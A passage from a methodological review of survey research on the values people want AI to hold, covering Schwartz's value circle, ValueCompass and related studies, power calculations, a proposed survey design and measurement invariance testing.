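Basic values apply across situations, but the 2022 ratings showed that the importance of AI values depends on the application. On the 0-to-1 scale, respondents rated autonomy 0.10 higher for the clinic than for the bank, and safety 0.06 higher. They rated fairness slightly lower for the clinic, but that difference could be due to chance.

The ValueCompass results suggest more stability. Respondents judged AI in healthcare, education, collaborative writing and public services, and their ratings for any two settings correlated between .92 and .98. These correlations probably overstate how alike the settings are, because the long list of statements includes some that few people would accept in any setting, such as that AI should take risks or seek adventure.

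Average ratings can change between applications even if the values form a circle. Everyone might care less about fairness in film recommendations than in other applications, while the people who care most about it are still those who care most about inclusiveness. It would be evidence against the circle if the correlations between values changed with the application. That seems possible for performance, because people want it from a clinic and from a streaming company for different reasons, but average ratings cannot show whether it happens.

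The 12 values also leave out much of what people pursue in their own lives. None is about wealth, status, pleasure, stimulation or tradition, and only performance is close to self-enhancement. Even if AI values formed a circle, this list would cover little more than one side of it, so researchers would see mostly positive correlations and have few opposites to examine.

This omission is the easiest problem to fix, but the new items need careful wording. ValueCompass includes power and hedonism by asking whether AI should earn money for its developers, be in charge and enjoy life's pleasures. Respondents rejected the idea of AI being in charge, and one objected that a medical AI should help doctors, not indulge in pleasures. It would make more sense to ask about the people who own or use the system, for example how important it is that an AI system gives its users an advantage over competitors,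 makes a profit for its owner, or is fun to use.

### Placing a value through the motive behind it

A defender of the circle can reply that people want each of these properties for some reason. If Schwartz's list of motives is complete, each AI value must serve at least one of them and can be placed on the circle accordingly. For example, people may want transparency, which is not itself a basic value, because they want to think independently or be safe.

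Schwartz's own research gives this reply some support, since the values that local researchers added to his questionnaire fitted in as he had predicted. But those values were still goals in people's own lives, and AI values are further removed from such goals.

The reply also has a practical weakness, because researchers who may choose a value's motive after seeing the data can fit any value into the circle. Transparency, for example, could go with self-direction if it correlates with creativity, or with security if it correlates with a wish for order. The placement is a test only if researchers make it before seeing the data and some result could count against it.

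An AI value may not have a clear place on Schwartz's circle even if his values correctly explain why people want it. Suppose half of a sample wants transparency in order to think independently and the other half wants it for protection. In the first half, ratings of transparency rise with self-direction and fall with security. In the second half, they do the opposite. If these relationships are equally strong, they cancel out, and transparency correlates with neither value in the whole sample. It then ends up in the middle of the circle, with no neighbours or opposites.

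If practitioners mostly wanted transparency for one of these reasons and the public for the other, it would have opposite places on the circle for the two groups. A score that combined transparency with self-direction would then measure different things in each group. Researchers can check for this by surveying the same people about their personal values and their AI priorities.

### Lists that extend or replace Schwartz's

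Several researchers have decided that Schwartz's categories are not enough for AI. Shen and colleagues kept his ten basic values and added a fifth higher-order group, "Desired Values for AI Tools", made up of usability (qualities such as accessibility, convenience and customisation) and human-likeness (resemblance to human intelligence and behaviour). They put transparency and explainability under human-likeness, which is a strange choice, since people often cannot explain their own decisions and a simple formula can be completely transparent.

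For ValueCompass, Shen and colleagues added 107 papers to the original 411. They had the language model GPT-4o summarise the values in each paper, checked the summaries and removed values already in Schwartz's theory. Eleven values remained, including interpretability, resilience and truthfulness. They sorted these into the same two parts.

Shen and colleagues' diagram shows the added group outside Schwartz's two axes, and they treat it as independent of them. If it is independent, people's ratings of usability should be unrelated to whether they favour self-transcendence over self-enhancement, or openness over conservation. Shen and colleagues did not report a test of this. They compared average ratings, the most common answers, and the answers of people and language models.

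The boundaries of the new group are also uncertain. The statement that AI should rely on accurate, verifiable facts appears under both self-direction, as factuality, and usability, as truthfulness. Another statement, about analysing information critically, appears under both self-direction and human-likeness. A survey cannot show that two categories differ by using the same statement for both.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) goes further and does not use Schwartz's theory. It aims to identify the values in the example conversations that developers use to train language models on human preferences. The researchers drew seven categories from 120 articles, mostly in philosophy and ethics journals: information seeking; wisdom and knowledge; duty and accountability; civility and tolerance; empathy and helpfulness; well-being and peace; and justice and rights.

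They give four reasons for preferring this list to Schwartz's:

- Its categories apply more directly to interactions between people and AI, while Schwartz's concern human motivation in general.
- Information seeking and knowledge matter for AI as an information technology, which Schwartz's theory predates.
- It covers accountability and the moderation of content, which they consider absent from Schwartz's theory.
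- Its categories are easier to translate into the behaviour of an AI system.

These are good reasons for a team that has to label conversations, but they have little bearing on whether AI values fit the circle. A category can be too broad for a particular job and still describe the motive correctly. Information seeking, for instance, relates easily to curiosity, which Shen and colleagues list under self-direction. The third reason is also weaker than it sounds, because the new list has no separate category for transparency.

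Obi and colleagues showed that people could apply their list consistently. Five annotators labelled the same 200 examples, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. But they labelled each example with only its most dominant value, so the labels cannot show which values tend to occur together. Both this list and the one by Shen and colleagues are proposals for sorting values, and neither study tested how the categories relate to one another.

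The lists also differ in how they classify values. Shen and colleagues, for example, place privacy under self-direction. *Value Imprint* lists it under duty and accountability in its table of categories, but treats it as a human right, under justice, when describing its results. Readers should check how each study defines privacy before comparing the findings.

### How to test for a circle

In the most direct test, researchers predict each value's place on the circle before looking at the answers, calculate the correlation between every pair of values, and check whether the correlations fall as the distance around the circle increases.

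Researchers also need to know how easily chance could produce the same pattern. Correlations that share a value are not independent, so an ordinary significance test can overstate the evidence. It is better to compare how well the predicted order fits the data with how well every other possible order fits. If rotations and mirror images count as the same, *k* values have (*k* − 1)!/2 circular orders, which is 181,440 for ten values, 360 for seven and only 12 for five. Correctly predicting the order of ten values is therefore much stronger evidence than correctly predicting the order of five.

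Multidimensional scaling places values on a map without requiring a prediction of where they will fall. If the values form Schwartz's circle, they should appear as a ring of points in the expected order. But the method produces a map from any data, including random answers, so researchers should check how well the distances on the map match the correlations and whether the same order appears in a second sample.

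Circular models are stricter. In the simplest version, the correlation between two values depends on the angle *d* between them:

correlation = *a* + *b* cos *d*

The constant *a* raises or lowers every correlation equally, as a general habit of giving high ratings would. The constant *b* measures how strongly the correlations depend on positions around the circle. If *b* is close to zero, there is no circle. If *a* is large, even opposites may correlate positively, which is one reason to centre ratings before looking for conflicts. A fuller model by the psychometrician Michael Browne allows more complicated curves and can estimate each value's position from the data.

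Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) provide a recent example of the distance test in *Value Faces*. They collected 79 chat logs from 18 people and divided them into 5,869 conversations. A language model rated how strongly the person expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation. The researchers then correlated the ratings, after removing differences between people's averages. The last column of the table shows the best-fitting curve, 0.07 + 0.21 cos *d*, for ten evenly spaced values. This calculation is not in their paper.

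| Steps apart | Angle | Pairs of values | Average correlation | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 36° | 10 | .26 | .24 |
| 2 | 72° | 10 | .09 | .13 |
| 3 | 108° | 10 | .03 | .00 |
| 4 | 144° | 10 | −.10 | −.11 |
| 5 (opposites) | 180° | 5 | −.17 | −.15 |

The averages fall at every step, and the curve comes within .05 of each. Individual pairs follow the pattern more loosely. The rank correlation between a pair's distance and its correlation was between −.54 and −.58 across versions of the analysis. A value of −1 would mean that more distant pairs always had lower correlations.

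A serious problem with taking this as evidence about people is that Koo and colleagues told the model to act as a psychology assistant specialising in Schwartz's theory, so it may have rated the values to fit the theory's account of which ones go together. Participants' own impressions of how they behaved in different relationships matched the direction of the model's ratings in 71% of the cases where participants took a side. This gives the ratings some support, but it does not show that the circular pattern came from the conversations.

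The data are also uneven, with enough evidence for the model to rate tradition in only 18% of conversations and universalism in 21%, compared with over 94% for self-direction. Most participants were students or graduates, and half were under 20. The study illustrates a circular pattern well but is rather weak evidence that one exists.

### The structure of values in language models

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a structure in the values that language models express, without starting from Schwartz's list. They used language models to extract value words from large collections of AI-generated text and reduced these to 123 values. They then paired each of 33 models with each of 21 instructions and measured how strongly the answers from each of the 693 pairings expressed each value.

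A statistical method for finding groups of correlated variables produced five factors:

- social responsibility, which includes equity, empathy and teamwork
- risk-taking, which includes boldness and adventure
- rule-following, which includes order and prudence
- self-competence, which includes confidence and achievement
- rationality, which includes objectivity, logic and reliance on evidence.

Four of these resemble parts of Schwartz's circle. Risk-taking, for example, is close to stimulation and correlated negatively with rule-following, as Schwartz would expect. Rationality, which has no obvious counterpart among his ten values, correlated positively with social responsibility and rule-following.

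Ye and colleagues fitted Browne's model to the five factors and concluded that they form a circle. Five factors can be arranged in a circle in only 12 ways, so this result is fairly easy to get. The instructions may also have helped produce it. In 19 of the 21, the AI model was told to act as an assistant with one of Schwartz's narrower values, such as a desire to be ambitious and successful. Much of the variation between the 693 combinations therefore came from Schwartz's theory.

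The study also compared how well its five factors and Schwartz's categories fit the data. The comparative fit index was .68 for the five factors, .56 for Schwartz's four higher-order values and .23 for his ten basic values, all well below the .90 that researchers usually want. The five factors did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz's system on a common measure of error. A language model sorted the 123 values into Schwartz's categories, and this sorting may account for some of those categories' poor fit.

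These results are only indirect evidence of what people want from AI. They describe differences between the texts that models produce under various instructions, and nobody was asked which qualities an AI system should have. How much a property varies between models doesn't show how much it matters to users, since a property that is important to every user may vary little.

Rationality is still a useful suggestion for a survey. ValueCompass respondents strongly supported AI that relies on verifiable facts and evidence-based judgements, but the 12 values of 2022 include these qualities only as part of performance. A new survey could ask about truthfulness separately. This question would also suit chatbots better than it suits the prediction systems in the 2022 scenarios.

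### What AI-value data would have to show

Neither the 2022 survey nor ValueCompass reports a test of whether AI values form a circular structure. Someone may have run one on other data.

The existing data could support only a rough attempt. Because respondents in 2022 rated the seven values across three scenarios, only six of each person's 21 possible pairs came from the same scenario. If the pairs were evenly distributed, about 360 of the 1,263 respondents rated any given pair in the same scenario, or about 90 for each application. Among the 140 practitioners, about 40 would have done so, or about 10 for each application. A correlation based on 40 people has a margin of error of about ±0.3, which is larger than most of the correlations in *Value Faces*.

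Everyone considered all 12 values when picking five, so researchers could check whether people who picked fairness were unusually likely to pick inclusiveness too. But because people could pick only five, someone who thinks fairness already covers inclusiveness may leave inclusiveness out, which would make neighbouring values look like opposites.

The published picks contain one hint of a circle. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the four values that practitioners picked more often than the public (fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity) belong near universalism and benevolence. Safety and performance, which practitioners picked less often than the public, are three to five steps away on the circle if they belong near security and achievement. Schwartz's theory predicts this pattern, in which a difference between groups rises on one side of the circle and falls on the other.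 However, the result would be the same if the values lay on a line from social ideals to practical requirements. Telling a circle from a line requires a second contrast, such as one between autonomy and safety.

ValueCompass has more complete data, because every respondent rated all 49 statements in two settings. With 72 people, though, each of the 1,176 correlations between statements would have a margin of error of more than 0.2. The statements are also about what AI itself should be like, which makes the results harder to relate to the 2022 values.

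A proper test would need a new survey with these features:

- Every respondent rates all the values for the same application, and the survey includes at least two applications.
- Each value has two or three items, so that researchers can separate a weak relationship from an unreliable measurement.
- The list includes values from every part of the circle, such as profit, competitive advantage, entertainment and respect for custom.
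- The researchers publish the expected position of each value before collecting the data, and say which values they cannot place.
- The sample includes several hundred practitioners and several hundred members of the public.

The data would support a circle if the correlations fell steadily with distance around the circle, the predicted order fit better than nearly all the alternatives, and the same order appeared in both applications and both groups. Instead, all the values might correlate positively even after researchers allowed for rating habits, which would suggest that people differ mainly in how much they care about responsible AI. The values might also form two or three clusters in no particular order, such as one for social values and another for reliability.

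If AI values did not form Schwartz's circle, researchers could still compare the level, priority and trade-offs of each value between practitioners and the public. They could also combine values that clustered together in both groups. But the fact that universalism and self-direction are neighbours in Schwartz's theory would not justify combining fairness and privacy, and researchers could not assume that a group that cares more about autonomy must care less about safety.

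## Measuring personal values and AI priorities separately

A survey of AI values alone cannot show whether practitioners and the public want different things from AI because they have different goals in life. To study both life goals and AI priorities, researchers can give each person a standard PVQ and a separate survey about AI, then relate the two sets of scores.

### What the second questionnaire adds

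If practitioners give fairness in AI a higher priority than the public does, they may care more about equal treatment in general. Or they may have the same basic values as the public but know more about how models discriminate, expect more harm from it, or have a job that makes them responsible for preventing it. An AI survey alone would show the same gap in each case, but PVQ scores help tell these explanations apart.

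| Basic values of the two groups | Link between basic values and AI priorities | Likely source of a gap in AI priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Different | Similar in both groups | Basic values, at least in part |
| Different | None in either group | Knowledge, risk or role |
| Similar | Similar in both groups | Knowledge, risk or role |
| Similar | Different in each group | The groups connect the same goals with different properties of AI |

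If the groups have different basic values, researchers can also estimate how much of the gap goes with them:

gap in fairness = (gap in universalism × slope) + remainder

The slope is how much the priority of fairness rises, within a group, for each one-unit increase in universalism. Suppose practitioners are 0.40 standard deviations higher than the public on universalism, the slope is 0.34, and the gap in fairness is 0.25. Universalism would then account for about 0.14 of the gap, and other factors would account for the remaining 0.11. Even a fairly large difference in basic values would explain only about half of a modest gap.

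The remainder does not show whether knowledge, risk or role is responsible, so the survey also needs questions about each of them. Random error in the PVQ makes the remainder look too large. With a reliability of .70, the measured slope and the part of the gap it explains would both be about 30% too small. The calculation also treats basic values as a cause of AI priorities, although a third characteristic, such as education, could affect both.

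### The precedent in political values

Researchers who study politics have already used two questionnaires, one for personal values and one for core political values. Core political values are general principles about how government and society should work, such as equality or law and order. Like AI values, they apply to one domain and are not goals in a person's own life.

*Basic Personal Values, Core Political Values, and Voting* (Schwartz, Caprara and Vecchione, 2010) surveyed 1,699 Italian adults before the 2006 national election and 1,030 after it. Basic values explained between 22% and 53% of the variation in each of eight political values. They also predicted how people voted, but political values fully accounted for this link. For example, someone who valued universalism might support equality and vote for a party that promised it.

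In *Basic personal values underlie and give coherence to political values*, Schwartz, Caprara and colleagues (2014) extended the study to about 8,500 adults in 15 countries. Respondents completed the PVQ-40 and rated their agreement with 18 political statements, such as "Police should have more powers to protect citizens." The table shows how two of the political values correlated with centred PVQ scores in the 12 countries without a communist past.

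| Basic value | Equality | Law and order |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | .34 | −.30 |
| Self-direction | .10 | −.33 |
| Stimulation | .04 | −.18 |
| Hedonism | .02 | −.13 |
| Achievement | −.10 | −.01 |
| Power | −.20 | .00 |
| Security | −.14 | .34 |
| Conformity | −.11 | .33 |
| Tradition | −.09 | .34 |
| Benevolence | .15 | −.16 |

In both columns, the correlations are positive on one side of the circle and negative on the other. Support for equality correlates positively with universalism and negatively with power, while support for law and order correlates positively with the three conservation values and negatively with self-direction and universalism.

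The individual links are moderate. A correlation of .34 means that universalism and support for equality share about 12% of their variation. Together, the ten basic values explained 21% of the variation in support for equality and 36% for law and order. Age, gender, education and income explained only 3% and 10%, respectively, and most of that overlapped with basic values. The samples may understate the role of these characteristics, because most were convenience samples that were more educated and urban than the general population.

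In Poland, Slovakia and Ukraine, some of the correlations changed sign. People there who valued security, conformity and tradition were more likely to support equality, with correlations of .13 to .17. Schwartz and colleagues had predicted this, because communist governments had justified themselves by promising security through equality. Researchers who use two questionnaires can therefore detect when groups link the same word to different goals, as practitioners and the public might with "transparency".

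### What made the links visible in politics

The researchers predicted in advance which basic values would correlate positively and negatively with each political value. All 55 predicted correlations were statistically significant for the 12 countries, but this is weak evidence because even tiny correlations are significant in samples of several thousand. The size and consistency of the correlations are stronger evidence: 49 of the 55 were stronger than .10, and 50 had the predicted direction in at least ten countries.

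Political statements also divide people. Many respondents oppose more police powers or want less government control of the economy, so basic values have plenty of variation to explain. In the 2022 AI survey, however, most people rated most of the values as very or extremely important. If nearly everyone gives safety the top rating, those ratings can hardly correlate with anything. Survey items about AI therefore need to be demanding enough for some people to disagree, for example by asking whether a company should delay a useful product until it works equally well for everyone.

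Using several statements for each political value helped, but only when they were all worded in the same direction. Schwartz and colleagues originally wrote two or three statements in favour of each value and two against it, so that people who agree with everything would not get high scores. The opposing statements worked so badly that the researchers dropped them all, which left two or three statements per value and no protection against habitual agreement. Centring the PVQ scores probably kept this tendency from greatly inflating the correlations between the two questionnaires.

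Some of the links may be strong because the questionnaires overlap. The highest correlation, .45, was between valuing tradition and supporting traditional morality, and one of the morality statements is about protecting "our traditional religious and moral values". The PVQ-40 measures universalism partly with a portrait of someone who wants everyone to have equal opportunities, which is also the subject of an equality statement. A question about AI fairness would overlap with the same portrait. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with only the universalism portraits about nature and tolerance.

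Political parties have also spent decades telling people which policies serve which values, while AI is a newer subject. Schwartz and colleagues mention early evidence that the links are stronger among educated people. Practitioners might therefore show stronger links than the public just because they have thought more about what each AI value involves.

Basic values are also fairly stable, which supports treating them as the starting point. Vecchione, Caprara and colleagues found in *Voting and values* that how Italians voted in 2006 affected their later political values but not their basic values. Working on AI might similarly change what people want from AI without changing their basic values. But a career lasts much longer than an election, so it could have a greater effect on basic values, and people with certain values may be more likely to choose to work on AI.

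### İlhan's survey of AI practitioners

The closest application of this design to AI is İlhan's (2025) master's thesis at Middle East Technical University, *Evaluating the Impact of Human Values on Responsible AI Development*. She surveyed 83 AI practitioners about their human values, using Schwartz's theory, and about ethical values in AI projects, and found no significant relationship between the two. Age, gender, education and the location of a practitioner's organisation seemed to have slight effects on ethical decisions. The context of the decision affected which ethical values practitioners put first, which fits the large differences between applications in the 2022 survey.

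If basic values had nothing to do with AI priorities, replacing practitioners with people who have different goals in life would not change the priorities of AI projects. But 83 people are too few to support this conclusion. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the link really exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest correlation that meets this standard is approximately

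r = tanh(2.80 ÷ √(n − 3))

where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 (for the 5% level) and 0.84 (for 80% power). With 83 people, r is .30. The table shows what happens with weaker correlations.

| True correlation | Power with 83 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 15% | 783 |
| .15 | 27% | 347 |
| .20 | 44% | 194 |
| .30 | 79% | 85 |

Only 16 of the 55 predicted correlations in the political study reached .30 in either direction. A survey of 83 people could easily have missed the other 39, even though basic values clearly matter in politics. If İlhan had found a correlation of zero, the 95% confidence interval would have run from −.22 to .22.

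Measurement error makes the problem worse. If the PVQ score had a reliability of .60 and the AI score .50, a true correlation of .40 would appear as about .22, and a survey of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting it. A fair comparison of the thesis with the political studies therefore requires knowing which values questionnaire İlhan used, whether she centred the scores, and how many correlations she tested.

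AI practitioners also differ from one another in their values. According to the August 2025 announcement of İlhan's thesis defence, when the sample was 80 people, designers valued universalism more than developers did and scored significantly higher on self-transcendence. The abstract of the final version, dated November, does not mention this difference. The subgroups must have been small, so the result is tentative, but a sample made up mostly of developers could give a misleading picture of everyone who builds AI.

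### Other studies of personal values and views on AI

Larger surveys have linked basic values to general attitudes to AI. In *AI and values*, Kero, Akyürek and Flaßhoff (2024) report a representative survey of 1,025 German internet users from March 2023. People who highly valued self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement or power were more positive about AI, and people who valued tradition were more negative. This pattern fits Schwartz's theory, which places those five values next to one another on the circle and tradition on the other side. ChatGPT users valued stimulation, hedonism and power more than non-users did, and conformity less.

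The German report gives the direction of these links but not their strength. It also measured acceptance of AI, which is different from priorities for it. Someone who values excitement may welcome AI and still insist that it be fair, and a traditional person may reject it for reasons unrelated to fairness.

For *Culturally-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, Lammert, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the PVQ-40 values questionnaire and a 13-item technology acceptance scale to 100 AI researchers in China and 100 in Germany. The Chinese group scored higher on self-enhancement (3.8 against 3.2 on a six-point scale) and conservation (4.0 against 3.5), and rated AI as more useful (4.3 against 3.8 on a five-point scale). They conclude that personal values and regulation together influence acceptance, but they report no correlation between the two questionnaires. The countries could differ in both values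 and acceptance without one difference explaining the other. To support their conclusion, they would need to show that people with higher self-enhancement scores within each country also accept AI more.

The scores also appear to be uncentred. Subtracting each country's average over the four higher-order values gives different results. This calculation is rough and uses the published averages, with differences given as Chinese minus German scores.

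| Higher-order value | Published difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | +0.6 | +0.35 |
| Conservation | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Openness to change | +0.2 | −0.05 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.3 | −0.55 |

The largest difference is now in self-transcendence, where the published difference was not statistically significant. The sample also poorly represents people who build AI. Only four of the 200 respondents gave computer science as their discipline, because researchers in any field could take part if they regularly used AI in their work.

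The largest recent study, *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), used World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries rather than Schwartz's questionnaires. It sorted respondents into 11 profiles by their values and social position, without using any answers about AI. Among people with an opinion, the share who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49.1% to 62.2% across the profiles, but most of the disagreement was between people with the same profile. The best predictor was optimism about science and technology in general, which is a belief about consequences, not a basic value. This supports measuring such beliefs separately from values, since they could easily explain much of a gap between practitioners and the public.

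The same value could also be linked to opinions of AI in opposite ways in different profiles. In one mostly secular profile, people who relied more on secular reasoning had a better opinion of AI. In another, whose members trusted institutions and belonged to civic groups, they seemed to have a worse one, though the evidence was weaker. Opposite links like these could cancel out if researchers pooled practitioners and the public.

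Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) come closer to measuring AI priorities in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* They asked 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States how strongly they supported adjusting AI output for four purposes: accuracy, safety, reducing bias, and promoting a vision of a better society. Accuracy and safety had the most support in both countries. The predictors included AI use, political ideology and support for free speech, but not basic values. AI use and support for free speech explained more of the variation in responses within Germany than within the United States.

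Support for free speech is a political value, so basic values might affect AI priorities indirectly, through political values, as they affected voting in Italy. For example, universalism could lead someone to support equality in politics and then fairness in AI. Controlling for political values would hide this path and make basic values look less important than they are.

### A specification for the survey

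The following design assumes that basic values are a main topic of the study and that there are about 350 people in each group.

| Part of the survey | Content | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | One question at the start | The portraits need the right pronouns |
| Basic values | PVQ-RR, 57 items, centred | Three items for each narrow value, so nine for universalism and six for security |
| AI values | Seven values with three items each, all worded in favour of the value | Several items reduce random error, and opposing items worked badly in politics |
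| Political values | Two equality and three law-and-order statements from the 15-country study | They show whether the PVQ works as expected in this sample |
| Knowledge, risk and role | A short quiz, the expected likelihood of specific harms, and responsibilities at work | They help to explain a gap that basic values do not |
| Science optimism | One question | It was the best predictor of opinions about AI in 24 countries |

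Each AI item should contain only one idea. For example, the 2022 definition of fairness can become three items, one each on equal treatment, stereotypes, and working equally well for everyone.

Half of the respondents should complete the PVQ first and the other half the AI survey. Someone who has just rated the safety of a medical system may pay more attention to the portraits about security, which would strengthen the measured link between safety ratings and security values. Comparing the two halves would reveal such an effect. Giving the questionnaires a week apart would reduce it, but some practitioners would not come back for the second one. The questions about politics, knowledge and risk should come last, because a quiz about AI could change how people rate it.

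Researchers should publish their predictions before collecting data. The ones below follow from the places of the AI values on Schwartz's circle.

| AI value | Highest correlation with | Lowest correlation with |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Universalism | Power |
| Safety of the public | Societal security | Self-direction |
| Human autonomy | Self-direction | Security |
| Profit for the system's owner | Power | Universalism |
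| Privacy, transparency and accountability | No prediction | No prediction |

The safety items need to specify whose safety they cover. If prioritizing public safety correlates more with universalism than with societal security, people probably want safe AI out of concern for strangers rather than a wish for order.

Universalism may also correlate with several AI values at once, because people who care about everyone's welfare may want AI to be better in every respect. Researchers should therefore test each prediction twice, once with the original AI ratings and once with each rating relative to that person's average. A link between universalism and fairness that appears only in the original ratings would suggest general concern about AI rather than a special priority for fairness.

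The researchers also need to decide in advance which result would count against a link between a basic value and an AI value. A reasonable threshold is a correlation of .15, at which the two share about 2% of their variation. With 350 people in a group, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .15. If the true correlation is zero, the study has about the same chance of producing a 95% confidence interval that lies entirely below .15. With 200 practitioners, the threshold would have to be .20 to keep the same chances.

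The prediction has failed if the confidence interval for the correlation between universalism and fairness lies entirely below the threshold in both groups. For example, an observed correlation of .03 among 500 people has an interval from −.06 to .12, which would count against a correlation of .15 or more. The same correlation among 83 people would be inconclusive because its interval, from −.19 to .24, extends above the threshold.

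The political statements help to interpret a failed prediction. If universalism correlates at about .30 with support for equality but not with fairness in AI, people's basic values probably have little to do with how much fairness they want from AI. If it correlates with neither, the problem is more likely to be the PVQ scores or the sample.

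## Testing whether the questions work alike in each group

Two groups can give different average ratings to an AI value that matters equally to both, because the same question may work differently in each group. Researchers usually check for this by testing measurement invariance with *multigroup factor analysis*, which compares how several questions about the same value relate to one another in each group. Nobody can run this test on the 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, because it had only one question for each value.

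Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* that passing the test only makes the groups' scores comparable, but the scores may still differ.

### What determines an average rating

Suppose a survey asks how important it is that a bank's AI system works equally well for applicants of every background, on a scale from 1 to 5. The factor model assumes that the answers depend on an underlying value, here concern for fairness in AI, which researchers cannot observe directly. Steinmetz, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Testing measurement invariance using multigroup CFA*, give the average answer that the model predicts for a group:

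expected answer = intercept + loading × latent mean

- The latent mean is the group's average concern for fairness in AI, which is what researchers want to compare.
- The loading is how much the answer rises when concern for fairness rises by one unit. If people who care a lot about fairness answer the item much like everyone else, the loading is close to zero and the item is a poor measure of fairness.
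- The intercept is the expected answer when the underlying value is zero. If one group has a higher intercept, its members give higher answers than equally concerned members of the other group.

In the invented example below, practitioners and the public have the same loadings and the same latent mean of 4. The two groups differ only in the intercept of the third item.

| Fairness item | Loading | Public: intercept | Public: average rating | Practitioners: intercept | Practitioners: average rating |
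|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone equally | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Does not reinforce stereotypes | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Works equally well for everyone | 0.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| All three items | | | 4.1 | | 3.9 |

These practitioners might rate the third item lower because they know no real system works equally well for everyone and hesitate to call an unattainable goal extremely important. Anyone who compared the overall averages would wrongly conclude that the practitioners care less about fairness. If the survey had included only the third item, the false gap would have been 0.6 points, and there would have been no other items to check it against.

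### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Researchers first fit the same factor model to both groups. They then add restrictions in steps and check whether the model still fits the data almost as well.

| Level | What researchers hold equal | What they can then compare | Usual criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The grouping of items | Nothing yet | CFI close to .95 or higher, RMSEA below .06, standardised loadings above .3 or .4 |
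| Metric | The grouping and the loadings | Relationships with other characteristics, as unstandardised slopes or covariances | CFI falls by no more than about .01 |
| Scalar | The grouping, loadings and intercepts | Latent means, as well as relationships | CFI falls by no more than about another .01 |

CFI stands for the comparative fit index. The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures misfit, so lower is better. A common rule allows it to rise by up to .015 at each step. Older studies relied on a chi-square significance test, which can lead researchers to reject a model over trivial differences when the sample is large.

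At the configural step, researchers may find that the items cluster differently in each group. For example, engineers use the same accuracy statistics to measure performance and to check whether a system works equally well for everyone, so their answers to an item about the latter might correlate with their answers about performance instead of fairness. Researchers would then have to move or drop the item. If no single arrangement of the items fits all the groups, they should describe each group separately.

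Equal loadings mean that the items reflect the underlying value equally well in both groups. If the stereotypes item had a much lower loading among practitioners, it would be a weaker measure of their concern for fairness. A study that combines the PVQ with an AI survey would need equal loadings to compare how strongly universalism predicts views on AI fairness in each group. A factor model also corrects this relationship for random error. Steinmetz and colleagues warn that with simple averages, a relationship can look weaker in one group only because that group's answers contain more error.

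The invented fairness items pass the configural and metric steps but fail the scalar step, because one item's intercept differs by 0.6 points between the groups. If researchers cannot fix a scalar failure, they can still compare relationships between variables across the groups, but the gap in average ratings is hard to interpret.

Research on how people's answers change over time suggests what a failure at each level might mean. Leitgöb and colleagues explain that people may redefine a concept, change how much its parts matter to them, or change their standard for a high rating. For example, someone who becomes an engineer might start to think of fairness as equal error rates, which could change how the items group together. Stereotypes might become less central to her idea of fairness, which would change a loading. Or she might start to reserve "extremely important" for things that can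 stop a product launch, which would change the intercepts. This theory of changing answers concerns changes within a person, and they note that nobody has yet adapted it to differences between groups.

Some studies also test *strict invariance*, which requires error variances to be equal across groups as well. Comparing latent means does not normally require it, but the standard model treats ratings as continuous, while respondents choose from a few ordered answers. In *Does strict invariance matter*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show that when the model accounts for this ordering, scalar invariance is enough for comparing latent means if items have three or more answers, but not if they have only two. The usual scalar test is therefore not enough for a top-five task, in which each value is either picked or not.

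The factor analysis should use the original ratings, not centred ones. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) explains how to run the tests in free software.

### When only some items differ

Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data, so researchers often settle for *partial invariance*. They find the restriction that worsens the fit most, let that loading or intercept differ between the groups, and test the model again. The usual rule is that they can compare latent means for a value if at least two of its items still have equal loadings and intercepts across the groups.

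In the invented example, they would let the third item's intercept differ between the groups. The other two items would then correctly show that practitioners and the public have the same latent mean.

Steinmetz and colleagues recommend at least three items per value. When they compared education groups in Germany, they had only two for universalism, so a difference in one intercept ruled out a proper comparison of averages. Methodologists also disagree about whether two equal items are enough. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a few studies found partial invariance insufficient, while a detailed 2019 simulation found it worked under various conditions.

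Two items can also agree because both are biased in the same way. Suppose the practitioners' reluctance to endorse unattainable goals lowered their ratings of both the second and the third item by 0.6 points. Both items have a loading of 0.8, so each would make the practitioners' latent mean look 0.75 lower than it is (0.6 ÷ 0.8). The item on equal treatment, the only unbiased one, would look like the exception, and a researcher who relied only on the statistics would let its intercept differ between the groups and report a false gap.

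Researchers therefore need a reason, from interviews or the wording, to think that a particular item is biased. They should also report the gap in latent means with and without the restriction on that item. If the two gaps are nearly the same, the difference in the item matters little in practice.

### Approximate invariance and alignment

Exact tests require the loadings and intercepts to be identical across groups, although tiny differences would hardly affect a comparison. *Bayesian approximate invariance* allows small differences. Researchers assume in advance that each difference between groups comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a small variance, usually 0.01. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so they expect about 95% of the differences to be between −0.2 and 0.2. They then check whether the whole model fits the data.

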